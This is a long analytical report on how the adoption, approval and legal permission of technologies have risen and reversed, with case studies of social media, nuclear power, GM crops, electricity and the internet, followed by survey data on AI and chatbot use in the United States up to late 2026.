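In January 2014 John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler, two doctoral students in mechanical engineering at Princeton, forecast that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. Their model, unlike the logistic curve, included users leaving the network.

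The standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into those who can catch a disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered (R). For Cannarella and Spechler, I stands for a network's users, S for people who might join, and R for people who have left or refuse to join. In the ordinary model, patients recover at a fixed rate. Cannarella and Spechler argued that people leave a network because their friends are leaving, so they made departure contagious too:

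dS/dt = −β × I × S / N

dI/dt = β × I × S / N − ν × I × R / N

dR/dt = ν × I × R / N

Here β is the rate at which users recruit new users, and ν is the rate at which leavers lead remaining users to leave. If R starts at zero, nobody ever leaves, and the middle equation becomes the logistic curve with growth rate β. If R starts even slightly above zero, it grows as long as the network has users. Cannarella and Spechler acknowledged that every network eventually declines in their model.

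They had no figures for active users, so they used the weekly number of Google searches for a network's name. They first fitted the model to searches for "MySpace". It followed the rise and fall well, with a squared error about 75% smaller than the ordinary epidemic model's. They then fitted it to searches for "Facebook", which had begun to drift down in 2013. In the best fit, once nearly everyone has joined, departures grow by about 5% a week. The share of users who have left rises from 1% to 50% in 21 months and reaches 80% about six months later. This put the collapse in late 2014 or early 2015. Two other curves that fitted nearly as well put it in July 2014 and February 2016. The paper's summary gave a window of 2015 to 2017, which was looser than these calculations.

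Facebook kept growing. The share of American adults using it rose from 58% in 2014 to 68% in 2016. The company reported 1.23 billion monthly users worldwide at the end of 2013 and more than 2 billion by mid-2017.

The search data were the most obvious problem. People who reach Facebook from a computer often type its name into Google, while people with the app on their phones open it directly. By the end of 2013 most of Facebook's daily users were already on phones, so searches could fall while use rose. Searches had also tracked MySpace's decline well, which made them seem more reliable than they were.

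The forecast also depended on about a year of data. Cannarella and Spechler noted that without the figures after 2012, a curve in which Facebook stayed the same size forever would also fit. Searches for "Facebook" had jumped by about 20% within a week in October 2012. They assumed that a change at Google had caused the jump and multiplied all later data, including the figures the forecast depended on, by 0.804. The assumption may have been right, but a forecast of collapse should not depend on a correction nobody could check.

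The more serious problem was the choice of model, which allowed only growth followed by collapse, so the data could affect only the date of the collapse. MySpace was also a poor guide, because its users had left for Facebook and the equations don't include a competing network. Tanaka and colleagues later tried to fix this. According to *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks* (2016), they applied the model to Japan, where Facebook displaced a local network called Mixi, and counted the new network's users as those who had "recovered" from the old one.

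Facebook's data scientists replied within days with a parody. They applied similar methods to Princeton's presence in online data and calculated that the university would have no students by 2021.

Cannarella and Spechler cited reports that Facebook was losing some of its younger users in 2013, and it went on to lose more than half of its American teenagers. The teenagers' departure did not spread to their parents. A model cannot represent this pattern if it treats everyone as equally exposed to everyone else.

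### What users would pay to be rid of

Use of social media has held up much better than approval of it. In 2020, Pew found that 64% of American adults thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country, and 10% thought the effect was mostly positive. Among teenagers, the share who said it mostly harmed people their age rose from 32% in 2022 to 48% in late 2024, but 14% said it mostly harmed them personally.

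Economists have tried to go beyond opinion by offering people money to stop using social media. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group of those who had asked for less than $102 to deactivate.

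Deactivating Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. The people who stopped knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy. Although they had demanded a substantial sum to stop, they reported slightly better well-being on average, by 0.09 standard deviations, and about four-fifths said the break had been good for them. Several weeks after it ended, the group that had stopped was still using the Facebook app 22% less than the comparison group.

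Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took part in much larger experiments before the 2020 election that found smaller gains. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. The longer deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. A gain of 0.06 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In exploratory analysis, people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect.

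Each of these participants quit while most of their friends stayed on, so the experiments measure being offline in a world that is still online. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, wanted to know what people would pay if everyone around them stopped too. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram in three steps:

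- the sum a student would want for deactivating an account for four weeks while everyone else carried on;
- the sum the student would want if the researchers also asked all the other participants at the university to deactivate for money;
- whether the student would pay, or would need to be paid, to have all participants deactivate, including the student.

Students had a reason to answer honestly. For the first question, for example, the researchers would draw an amount at random and make the deal only if the student had said it was acceptable. A student who exaggerated could miss a good offer but could not raise the amount. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students.

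The final figures are in Bursztyn and colleagues' 2026 policy brief:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users want to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users want when others may quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Share of non-users who would pay for everyone to quit | 83% | 56% |

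The TikTok averages show how the trap works. An average user on a campus where everyone has TikTok is $24 worse off than on a campus without it. Quitting alone would cost the user another $55, for a total loss of $79. It therefore makes sense to use TikTok, but each person who joins adds to the pressure on those who haven't. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, a platform's early users mostly benefit from it, but as it grows, more people join to avoid being left out. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wanted switched off, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as the main reason.

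People may use social media because refusing it has become unpleasant, so widespread use is weak evidence that they accept it. In Bass's model, the coefficient of imitation rises in the same way whether people copy their friends for this reason or because the product is good. Rogers noted that the late majority adopts partly under peer pressure, but he did not suggest that the early majority might come to regret adopting.

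The result is strong for TikTok, where 60% of users would pay for a campus-wide break, and much weaker for Instagram, where fewer than half would. Only 33% of TikTok users said outright that they would rather live in a world without it, so some of those willing to pay probably wanted a four-week break and not abolition. In Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 draft, students put the chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubt probably did not inflate the result.

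A general dislike of technology companies or phones cannot explain the pattern either, since students in an otherwise identical experiment valued maps apps highly, and only 5% wanted a world without those apps. But all the participants were college students, who live close together and care a great deal about what other students are doing, so the sums would probably be different among 50-year-olds.

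### How much harm?

Researchers disagree about how much harm social media does, especially to teenagers. One of the best studies finding harm, *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), uses Facebook's gradual expansion across American colleges from 2004. It compares students' answers to a long-running health survey at colleges that already had Facebook with answers at colleges still waiting for it. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Because Facebook opened to a whole campus at once, the estimate includes the effect on students who did not join, which experiments that have individuals deactivate their accounts miss. However, Facebook in 2004 had no algorithmic video, and hardly anyone used it on a phone.

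The sceptics' best-known evidence is statistical. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared the spread of Facebook in 72 countries with the well-being of nearly a million people and found no sign of widespread psychological harm. The US National Academies concluded in a late 2023 report that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

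A tiny average effect can hide serious harm to a few people, which an analysis of whole countries cannot detect. Correlations also do not clearly establish cause, since struggling students may turn to their phones more. In data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, students' mathematics scores tend to fall as time on social media rises, but those who browse for one to three hours on weekend days outperform their peers.

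The experiments are better at establishing cause, and they suggest a small average harm. None of those described here included children under 16, whom governments have since tried to keep off the platforms.

### Governments step in

A government can ban a platform at the height of its popularity. In June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, India banned TikTok, which had about 200 million users there, and 58 other Chinese apps. The ban was still in force five years later. Indian users moved largely to Instagram and YouTube, so the ban had little effect on social media use overall.

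A US law passed in April 2024 required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and TikTok went dark for less than a day before President-elect Donald Trump promised not to enforce it. A year later, a group of investors completed its purchase of most of the American business. Meanwhile, the share of American adults using TikTok rose from 33% in 2024 to 37% in 2025.

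Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025. Police killed at least 19 people in the protests that followed, which were also about corruption. The government lifted the block that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. The ban was impossible to sustain because so many people used the platforms, but India kept its ban on TikTok despite the app's large user base there.

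Age limits have met far less resistance, perhaps because the people who lose access cannot vote. Australia's parliament passed the first national ban on accounts for under-16s in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. It initially covered Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, X, YouTube, Reddit, Kick and Twitch. Companies that fail to take reasonable steps to enforce it face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and anyone can still watch YouTube without an account.

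In January 2026 the Australian government announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or dormant. The figure also doesn't count new accounts that children opened. Age checks are weakest around the cut-off because software that estimates age from a face cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. An older sibling can also pass the check for a younger one. Surveys in the first months found many under-16s still using their accounts.

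Australia's online safety regulator has commissioned a study that will follow children and their parents for at least two years. The trap suggests that the study should look at whether a ban removes most of a child's friends from a platform or only those who obey it. If most of them leave, staying away becomes much easier, even for a child who could get round the rules. If only those who obey leave, they are left out while the others keep their accounts. A ban that only partly works could therefore be worse for some children than no ban.

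Other governments started to follow before any results were in:

| Country | Step | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Parties in parliament agreed on a limit, November 2025 | 15 |
| France | National Assembly voted for a limit, January 2026 | 15 |
| Britain | House of Lords voted for a limit, January 2026 | 16 |
| Spain | Prime minister announced a limit, February 2026 | 16 |

Most teenagers in the Youth Endowment Fund's survey of England and Wales supported age restrictions, although those closest to violence said they would get round them. The share of respondents who had seen violent content on social media fell from 70% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. In July 2025, Britain began requiring platforms to protect children from some harmful content, which may have contributed to the fall.

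Bursztyn and colleagues think their findings support several kinds of restriction, including taxes and especially rules against design features that make people afraid of being left out. In the United States, families and states have sued companies over how they designed and promoted their apps, because a 1996 law, Section 230, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. In Los Angeles, a young woman who had started using YouTube and Instagram as a small child argued that features such as endless scrolling had hooked her and damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

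The New Mexico penalty is less than Meta's daily revenue. The Los Angeles verdict may matter more, because lawyers chose the case as an early test for thousands of similar claims. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, rejected the findings and said they would appeal.

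## What the five histories share and where they differ

Across the five histories, smooth stage models described adoption better than they described approval or permission. In the table below, a "smooth" measure rose and then levelled off, a "stalled" one stopped rising for years when an S-curve would have kept rising, a "reversed" one fell for a sustained period, and a "split" one moved in opposite directions in different countries.

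| | Adoption | Intensity of use | Approval | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Stalled (US, 1930–35) | Smooth (US homes) | Reversed (New York, 1889) | Reversed (New York, 1889) |
| Internet | Smooth (US) | Smooth | Reversed slightly (US, 2014–18) | Split |
| Nuclear power | Split | Stalled (world output, 2006–24) | Reversed, then recovered (US) | Split |
| Genetically modified crops | Split | Split | Reversed (US, 2016–18) | Split |
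| Social media | Smooth, with a low ceiling (US) | Split | Reversed (US teenagers, 2022–24) | Split |

Several marks are judgement calls. Nobody polled New Yorkers about electricity in 1889, so that mark is based on how the crowds and the mayor reacted. The internet's loss of approval is a drop of six percentage points between two polls. Nuclear power is marked as stalled based on its output, but it would count as reversed based on its share of the world's electricity. Social media counts as smooth even though MySpace collapsed, because most people who left MySpace joined another platform.

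Every approval cell is a plain reversal, but no adoption cell is. Part of this contrast comes from measurement. Pollsters probably start asking about a technology when it becomes controversial, so their surveys tend to catch the bad years. Nearly 200 governments can each withdraw permission, and a few are enough to make a split. Adoption measures can also miss setbacks, since the usual count of internet users can miss even a blackout as long as Iran's. But measurement can't explain the whole gap. Genetically modified crops in America, for example, lost public approval while farmers kept planting them.

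Where adoption fell, a handful of organisations usually made the decision: governments and utilities for reactors, three cotton companies in Burkina Faso, and a few big buyers of American potatoes. Millions of households or farmers almost never gave up a whole technology at once. Smooth stage models therefore work best when many people each make their own choice.

### Six explanations

The next table lists the outcome of each case and six factors that might explain it. The first five should make a restriction more likely to last, and the sixth, pressure from rival countries, should make it less likely.

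| | Electricity | Internet | Nuclear power | Modified crops | Social media | Worst fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasting restriction?** | No | Some countries | Some countries | Many countries | Too early to tell | |
| A few actors can veto | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internet |
| Harm or building in visible places | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Social media |
| Good substitute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | For single platforms | Electricity |
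| Users see little benefit | No | No | Yes | Shoppers, yes | No | Social media |
| One accident can stand for the whole | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Modified crops |
| Rival countries press on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Modified crops |

**Vetoes.** The economic historian Joel Mokyr has a simple model of who decides. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, writes society's decision on a new technique, G, as a weighted mix of three procedures:

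G = α × M + β × D + (1 − α − β) × V

M is what the market would decide, D is what an authorised body such as a parliament, court or expert panel would decide, and V is the result of a popular vote. The weights α and β are roughly the shares of decisions that go to the market and to the authorised body. People who expect to lose in one arena try to move the decision to another. This can work because buyers' influence on the market depends on how much they spend, while each citizen has one vote, so a technology can sell well and still be rejected in a popular vote. Mokyr quotes an Indian businessman who said that the average Indian has "one side that is a consumer and one that is a voter".

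For hybrid corn, α was close to 1. Mokyr observes that doubts about health or safety almost always reduce α, and nuclear power and modified crops began with a small one. A seller in an open market needs only some willing buyers, but an application to plant a modified crop in Europe has to pass five separate steps. If each step had an 80% chance of success, only about a third of applications would pass all five. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, suggests that officials use their vetoes because they are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good.

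The internet fits this explanation worst. Dozens of governments have shut it down, but seldom for long, and a veto is of little use to a government that cannot sustain it.

The social psychologist Martin Bauer notes in *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology* (1995) that a country either builds reactors or does not, whereas people can use computers for one task or for fifty. Objections to many small choices are scattered, so they seldom grow into a movement. Bauer ranked resistance as strongest against nuclear power, weakest against information technology and in between for biotechnology, which he called "the great unknown". Reactors are now in 31 countries and modified crops in 30.

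A visible site can give opponents of a technology something to organise against, but not all the histories fit this pattern. A nuclear reactor has a fixed location and people living nearby. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of cases by a research group that studies the future of AI, dates American resistance to nuclear power from 1964, when a plan for a plant at Bodega Bay in California fell through, and describes local opposition growing into a national movement. New York's lighting wires were just as visible, but companies could bury them. Protesters can also find fields of genetically modified maize, but Americans have lived beside them for thirty years with little protest. Social media fits the pattern worst. It has no comparable site and its harms are spread across millions of homes, yet governments on several continents have moved against it.

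People lose little from a ban when they have a close substitute. European farmers had ordinary maize, utilities had coal and gas, and Indian TikTok users had Instagram. Iranians who sold goods through Instagram had nothing comparable. Electricity complicates this pattern. New York's streets went back to gas in 1889 and kerosene lit millions of homes for decades after that, yet no lasting restriction on electricity followed. *Change's Challengers*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that electricity eventually proved safer, cheaper and more useful than either fuel, so a substitute helps sustain a ban only while it stays competitive.

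Obvious benefits to users separate the two smoothest histories, electric light and the internet, from the two most restricted, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A contributor to *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), the volume Bauer edited, wrote that the benefits of information technologies "hardly need explanation". By contrast, electricity from a reactor is the same as any other, and shoppers gained nothing noticeable from modified soya. The pattern does not hold for social media, which users value but many wish everyone would give up, or for Golden Rice, which benefits the people who eat it.

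**Accidents.** Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and that opponents of deliberately infecting volunteers in vaccine trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. He can't tell whether such events changed the course of a technology or only give its opponents a good example. Three Mile Island came too late to explain the collapse in American reactor orders, but Italy and Germany both turned against nuclear power soon after major accidents abroad. Bauer adds that people respond more to the size of a danger, and to whether anyone can control it, than to its probability. Accidents explain the case of modified crops least well, because Europe has kept them out of nearly all its fields since the 1990s without any accident.

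Countries have given up technologies while their competitors kept using them, even though many people argue that competition rules this out. Germany closed its nuclear reactors while France, next door, kept running its own. European farmers still plant almost no genetically modified crops, although the United States, Canada and Argentina won a trade case over Europe's delays on them. Those rivals made it easier for Europe to abstain, because it could import their feed. A country that stops can also catch up later. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* observes that copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one. Countries also copy each other's restrictions. Australia's age limit for social media accounts soon had imitators in Europe.

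No single factor fits all five cases, but a combination of two comes close. Restrictions have lasted where somebody could veto the technology and the people affected had a decent substitute. Both conditions held for nuclear power and modified crops in many countries. New York in 1889 had a substitute but no durable veto, and Iran had a veto but no substitute. The combination also fits India's ban on TikTok and China's internet filter, since Chinese users have domestic alternatives to the sites it blocks.

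### How long reversals lasted

Governments often undo a restriction, but use seldom recovers.

| Restriction | Did permission return? | Use since |
|---|---|---|
| New York's overhead lighting wires, 1889 | No, companies buried the wires | Recovered and grew |
| Sweden's nuclear phase-out, 1980 | Yes, after 30 years | 12 reactors in 1988, 6 now |
| Italy's nuclear vote, 1987 | Partly, after 39 years | No reactors |
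| EU halt on modified crops, 1998 | For imports, after about 5½ years | Hardly any planting |
| Belgium's nuclear phase-out, 2003 | Yes, after 22 years | 7 reactors in 1988, 2 now |
| India's moratorium on modified aubergine, 2010 | No, after 16 years | No authorised planting |
| Japan's reactor shutdown, 2011–12 | Plant by plant, from 2015 | Far below the 2010 level |
| India's TikTok ban, 2020 | No, after five years | Users moved to other apps |
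| Iran's internet blackout, 2026 | Partly, after 88 days | Still restricted months later |

Permission was at least partly restored in six of the nine cases. Use returned to its old level only in New York, where the companies had removed the hazard that people objected to. The table leaves out restrictions that failed almost at once, such as Nepal's block on social media, so it makes restrictions look more durable than they are on average.

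Korzekwa argues that restrictions on nuclear power reinforce themselves. Builders normally cut costs as they gain experience, so when a country builds fewer reactors, its builders learn less, its reactors stay expensive, and utilities order even fewer. France fits this explanation badly, because costs there rose while the state was building one reactor after another. A simpler explanation is that owners, suppliers and investors move on to other projects, as they had in Sweden by the time its phase-out ended.

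Opponents of a technology can achieve their aims through delay alone. Don Young, then a congressman from Alaska, said of the firm behind a genetically modified salmon, "If I can keep this up long enough, I can break that company," as quoted in the Cato Institute's review of a book by Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of innovation.

### Do opponents ever win?

People who expect a backlash to fade can cite many historical examples. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* begins in Venice in the early 1470s, when a monk and scribe called Filippo de Strata begged the Doge to act against the printing press. He complained that printers were corrupting girls with cheap copies of Ovid and ruining scribes like himself, but the Doge ignored him.

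The essay's main example is the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. They had a real grievance, as wages stagnated for decades while profits rose. But they never numbered more than a few thousand in an industry of up to a million, and many were skilled men defending a protected trade. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital crime. Few people outside the affected towns objected, because most of the country stood to gain cheaper cloth. The winners outweighed the losers because there were many more of them and each gained enough to care. The essay argues that hardly any guild or union has ever blocked a technology completely in the long run. *Lessons from the History of Technology Diffusion and Adoption*, a report by Nelles, Salihu and colleagues for the British government's research funder, also concludes that machine-breaking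 slowed steam-powered factories without stopping them.

Juma's book extends the argument over almost 600 years. According to *Innovation and Its Enemies*, a summary by the Belfer Center, his research centre at Harvard, he examines coffee, printing, margarine, farm machinery, electricity, refrigeration, recorded music, modified crops and the modified salmon. The first seven are now so ordinary that few people know they were ever opposed. The same process may be at work in the five histories here, and a critic could fairly say that Europe is just taking longer to accept modified crops than Venice took to accept printed books.

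Juma does not go that far, and the summary says that resistance "is not always futile". The Issues in Science and Technology review of his book puts the delay to printing in the Ottoman Empire at four centuries, though an official press printed secular books in Turkish from the 1720s. Of his nine technologies, only the two most recent still face serious opposition. They may need more time to be accepted, or opponents may now have better ways to resist. De Strata could only write to the Doge, and most Luddites could not vote. Neither had a licensing agency to lobby or an environmental law to sue under.

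On the other side of the dispute, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). Grace's most striking example is American regulators' ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also objects to treating temporary delays as if they were no delay at all.

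AI Impacts, the group she works with, has tried to make such claims more exact. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Modified crops are on its list of plausible cases that nobody has yet examined. For nuclear power, it estimates the value forgone at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The main weakness, which Korzekwa concedes, is that it is often unclear who could have captured the gain. Italy and Germany are better examples than the American utilities that cancelled reactors in the 1970s, because demand for power had slowed and those utilities were mostly not resisting a temptation.

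Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, makes the broadest case that technologies can be abandoned, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear-weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Planners also dropped radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but says many need much more analysis. Some are doubtful, such as the decline of early electric cars. He attributes it to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to tour, but weak batteries explain it at least as well. He also finds that restraint came more easily where development was long and uncertain, nothing made money along the way, and a single institution was in charge. None of these conditions held for the internet or social media, which earned money early and had many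 owners.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as winning. Opponents have lost all five cases if they have to wipe out a technology everywhere for good, but they have won several times if a twenty-year delay in a large economy counts. Transformer's view is reasonable on whether Europeans will ever grow modified crops on a large scale, but Grace's would have given a much better forecast of European seed sales for 2010. Most forecasts that governments and companies rely on look ahead ten or twenty years.

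Opponents also change technologies that they fail to stop, as when New York got buried wires and Europe got labels on food. Bauer compares resistance to acute pain, which signals that something is wrong and makes people change what they are doing. He expected the public to react faster over time, because by his count controversy began about 20 years after the first commercial use of nuclear power, 12 to 15 years after that of information technology and 8 to 10 years after that of biotechnology. Electricity doesn't fit that trend, since New York's panic came only seven years after Edison's first station opened there.

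### Two selection effects

Both sides draw on biased samples. Large collections of adoption histories mostly cover technologies that succeeded, and researchers often cut off the years of decline, as Wagenvoort did. In *Innovation and its enemies*, an interview with the science academy TWAS, Juma said that very few new technologies ever come into use. Maas adds that unbuilt technologies leave little historical record, so historians undercount cases of restraint. These biases make failure and reversal look rarer than they are.

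The five histories overrepresent technologies that met resistance. People write books about nuclear power and genetically modified crops because of the trouble they caused. There is less reason to write a case study of mobile phones, which the Cato Institute's review mentions as having spread with relatively little protest, or of the dishwasher, which met no mass opposition. Electricity and the internet were less contested, but they are famous, and the disputes over them are well documented.

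The two biases can push estimates far apart. Suppose, for example, that 10% of technologies suffer a serious reversal. If a reversal makes a technology half as likely to enter a dataset of successes, about 5% of that dataset will have had one. If it makes a technology five times as likely to become a famous case, about 36% of famous cases will have had one. A researcher could honestly report either number. Averaging them would not correct the errors, because nobody knows the size of either bias. A better sample would follow every technology that came on the market in some past year, including the ones that vanished.

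### What five cases can support

The five histories contain several clear counterexamples to the claims that approval always follows use and that permission is never withdrawn once granted, so we can safely reject both. They also show that a restriction can outlast a twenty-year forecast.

The five histories provide many more than five observations, because each includes events at different times and some include decisions in different places. Dates can rule out a cause within a single case. Reactor orders fell before the Three Mile Island accident, for example, so the accident can't have caused that fall. Comparisons between places show how decisions differed over the same or similar technology, as with India and Bangladesh on the same genetically modified aubergine, and France and Germany on similar reactors.

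The five histories cannot show how often reversals happen, because they are not a random sample. If they were, a fall in approval in all five would imply, with 95% confidence, that approval falls for at least 55% of technologies.

Five cases are also too few to choose among six explanations. If each explanation matched each case only by the toss of a coin, there would still be a 71% chance that at least one fitted four or more of the five. The pairing of a veto with a substitute is even more suspect, because it was picked from 15 possible pairs after the results were known. It is a hypothesis to test on new cases, such as fracking or human cloning.

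The cases are also not independent. Bauer assumed that the fight over nuclear power had shaped the later ones, and Greenpeace campaigned against both reactors and genetically modified crops. Politicians who remembered one controversy handled the next one differently, so the later histories are only partly new evidence.

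## AI use, approval and permission up to late 2026

More than a billion people now use artificial intelligence (AI), or about one in six people online. Most of them use chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer typed questions in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it has been public for only about four years.

### Who uses AI

About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report on a survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The share using ChatGPT was 44%, more than double that in 2023. Social media took six years to go from 5% of American adults to half. Chatbots had an advantage because nearly everyone already owned the phone or computer needed to use them.

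Pew changed its question between the two surveys. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* notes that the 2024 survey asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. The change probably did not cause the rise, since the old wording would also have counted anyone who tried a chatbot once and gave it up.

About half of adults don't use chatbots. Of these, about seven in ten told Pew they were unlikely to use one in the next year, and 21% thought it likely. If that 21% all started and nobody stopped, about 60% of adults would be users. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, far more than cited not knowing how. But 60% is not necessarily a ceiling, because people who stayed off the internet around 2010 gave similar answers, and most of them later went online.

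The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the longest official series on AI use by American businesses. The Bureau has changed its AI question twice, and those changes matter more than most of the rises and falls that commentators have argued over.

| When | Use the Census Bureau asked about (in the last two weeks) | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
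| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Early October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | – |

The 2023 and late 2025 figures come from Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, and the next two from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that tracks the Census data. Under either wording, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives a growth rate of about 0.5 a year. Griliches estimated that hybrid corn spread across Iowa's corn acreage about twice as fast. The change in wording accounts for almost all of the rise from 10% to 17% in late 2025, because a marketing department that drafts e-mails with a chatbot counts under the new question and may not have counted under the old one.

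In October 2026, the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question about AI use to comply with an executive order, according to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new question explains that SI was "formerly referred to" as AI. Business owners who would say they use AI might still hesitate to say they use "Super Intelligence", so a drop in the series after that date would be weak evidence that firms had stopped using AI.

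One reported decline in AI use has already proved to be a false alarm. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use among companies with 250 or more employees fell from about 14% in July to 12% in August. Use also dipped in some smaller size groups. Apollo's headline was that adoption was trending down for large companies.

A two-point drop over one summer does not amount to a reversal, and the survey's design makes such small dips hard to interpret. The Bureau sends the questionnaire to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses every two weeks, and each business answers only once in twelve weeks, so consecutive results come from different firms. The chart averaged six surveys at a time, which covers the whole group once but still leaves room for sampling error. Within a few months the Bureau had changed the question, so the old series is too short to show whether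 use recovered. Under the new wording, use among the largest firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

Other counts of business use are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. The data come from the company card issuer Ramp and cover its own customers, who are probably keener on new software than the average firm. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia use AI, based on responses from nearly 6,000 senior executives.

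Part of the gap comes from how surveys weight firms. Most American employers have fewer than five staff, and the Census figures count every firm equally, whatever its size. About 23% of the smallest firms used AI in October 2026. A survey that gives more weight to large employers will find more use without contradicting the Census Bureau.

### How much they use it

American workers report using AI more often, though most still don't use it every day. The polling company Gallup has asked them about it since 2023. The table combines Gallup's figures from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and two articles by Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

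| US workers | 2023 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 21% | 46% | 50% | 52% |
| Use it a few times a week or more | – | about 25% | 28% | 30% |
| Use it daily | – | 12% | 13% | 15% |
| Say their employer has brought in AI tools | – | 38% | 41% | 47% |

Daily users made up about 26% of all users in late 2025 and 29% by spring 2026. Both the number of users and the share who use AI daily are rising, but for now new users account for more of the growth than heavier use does.

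Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the threshold for counting someone as a user. Gallup's 52% includes someone who has asked a chatbot for help three times this year. Pew found in February that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. The Next Web (2026) cites a lower Pew figure, 21% of workers using AI in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024. All three could be accurate, but comparing one pollster's 2024 figure with another's 2026 figure can produce widely different growth rates.

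More than two-thirds of executives in the four-country survey used AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The Census Bureau found similar results for employment. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their total employment in the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The shares were nearly identical two years earlier.

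American factories had likewise gained little from electric motors by 1919. The executives predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. These are averages across whole firms and give little information about what heavy users do. In Pew's survey, 4% of adults said they used chatbots almost constantly, and another 12% said several times a day.

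People who use chatbots mostly find them useful. Three in ten American adults said chatbots made them more productive, while 5% said less productive. About 20% said chatbots made them more creative, and 11% said less creative. If approval followed use as stage models predict, these experiences should have improved people's view of AI as a whole by now.

### Opinion in the United States

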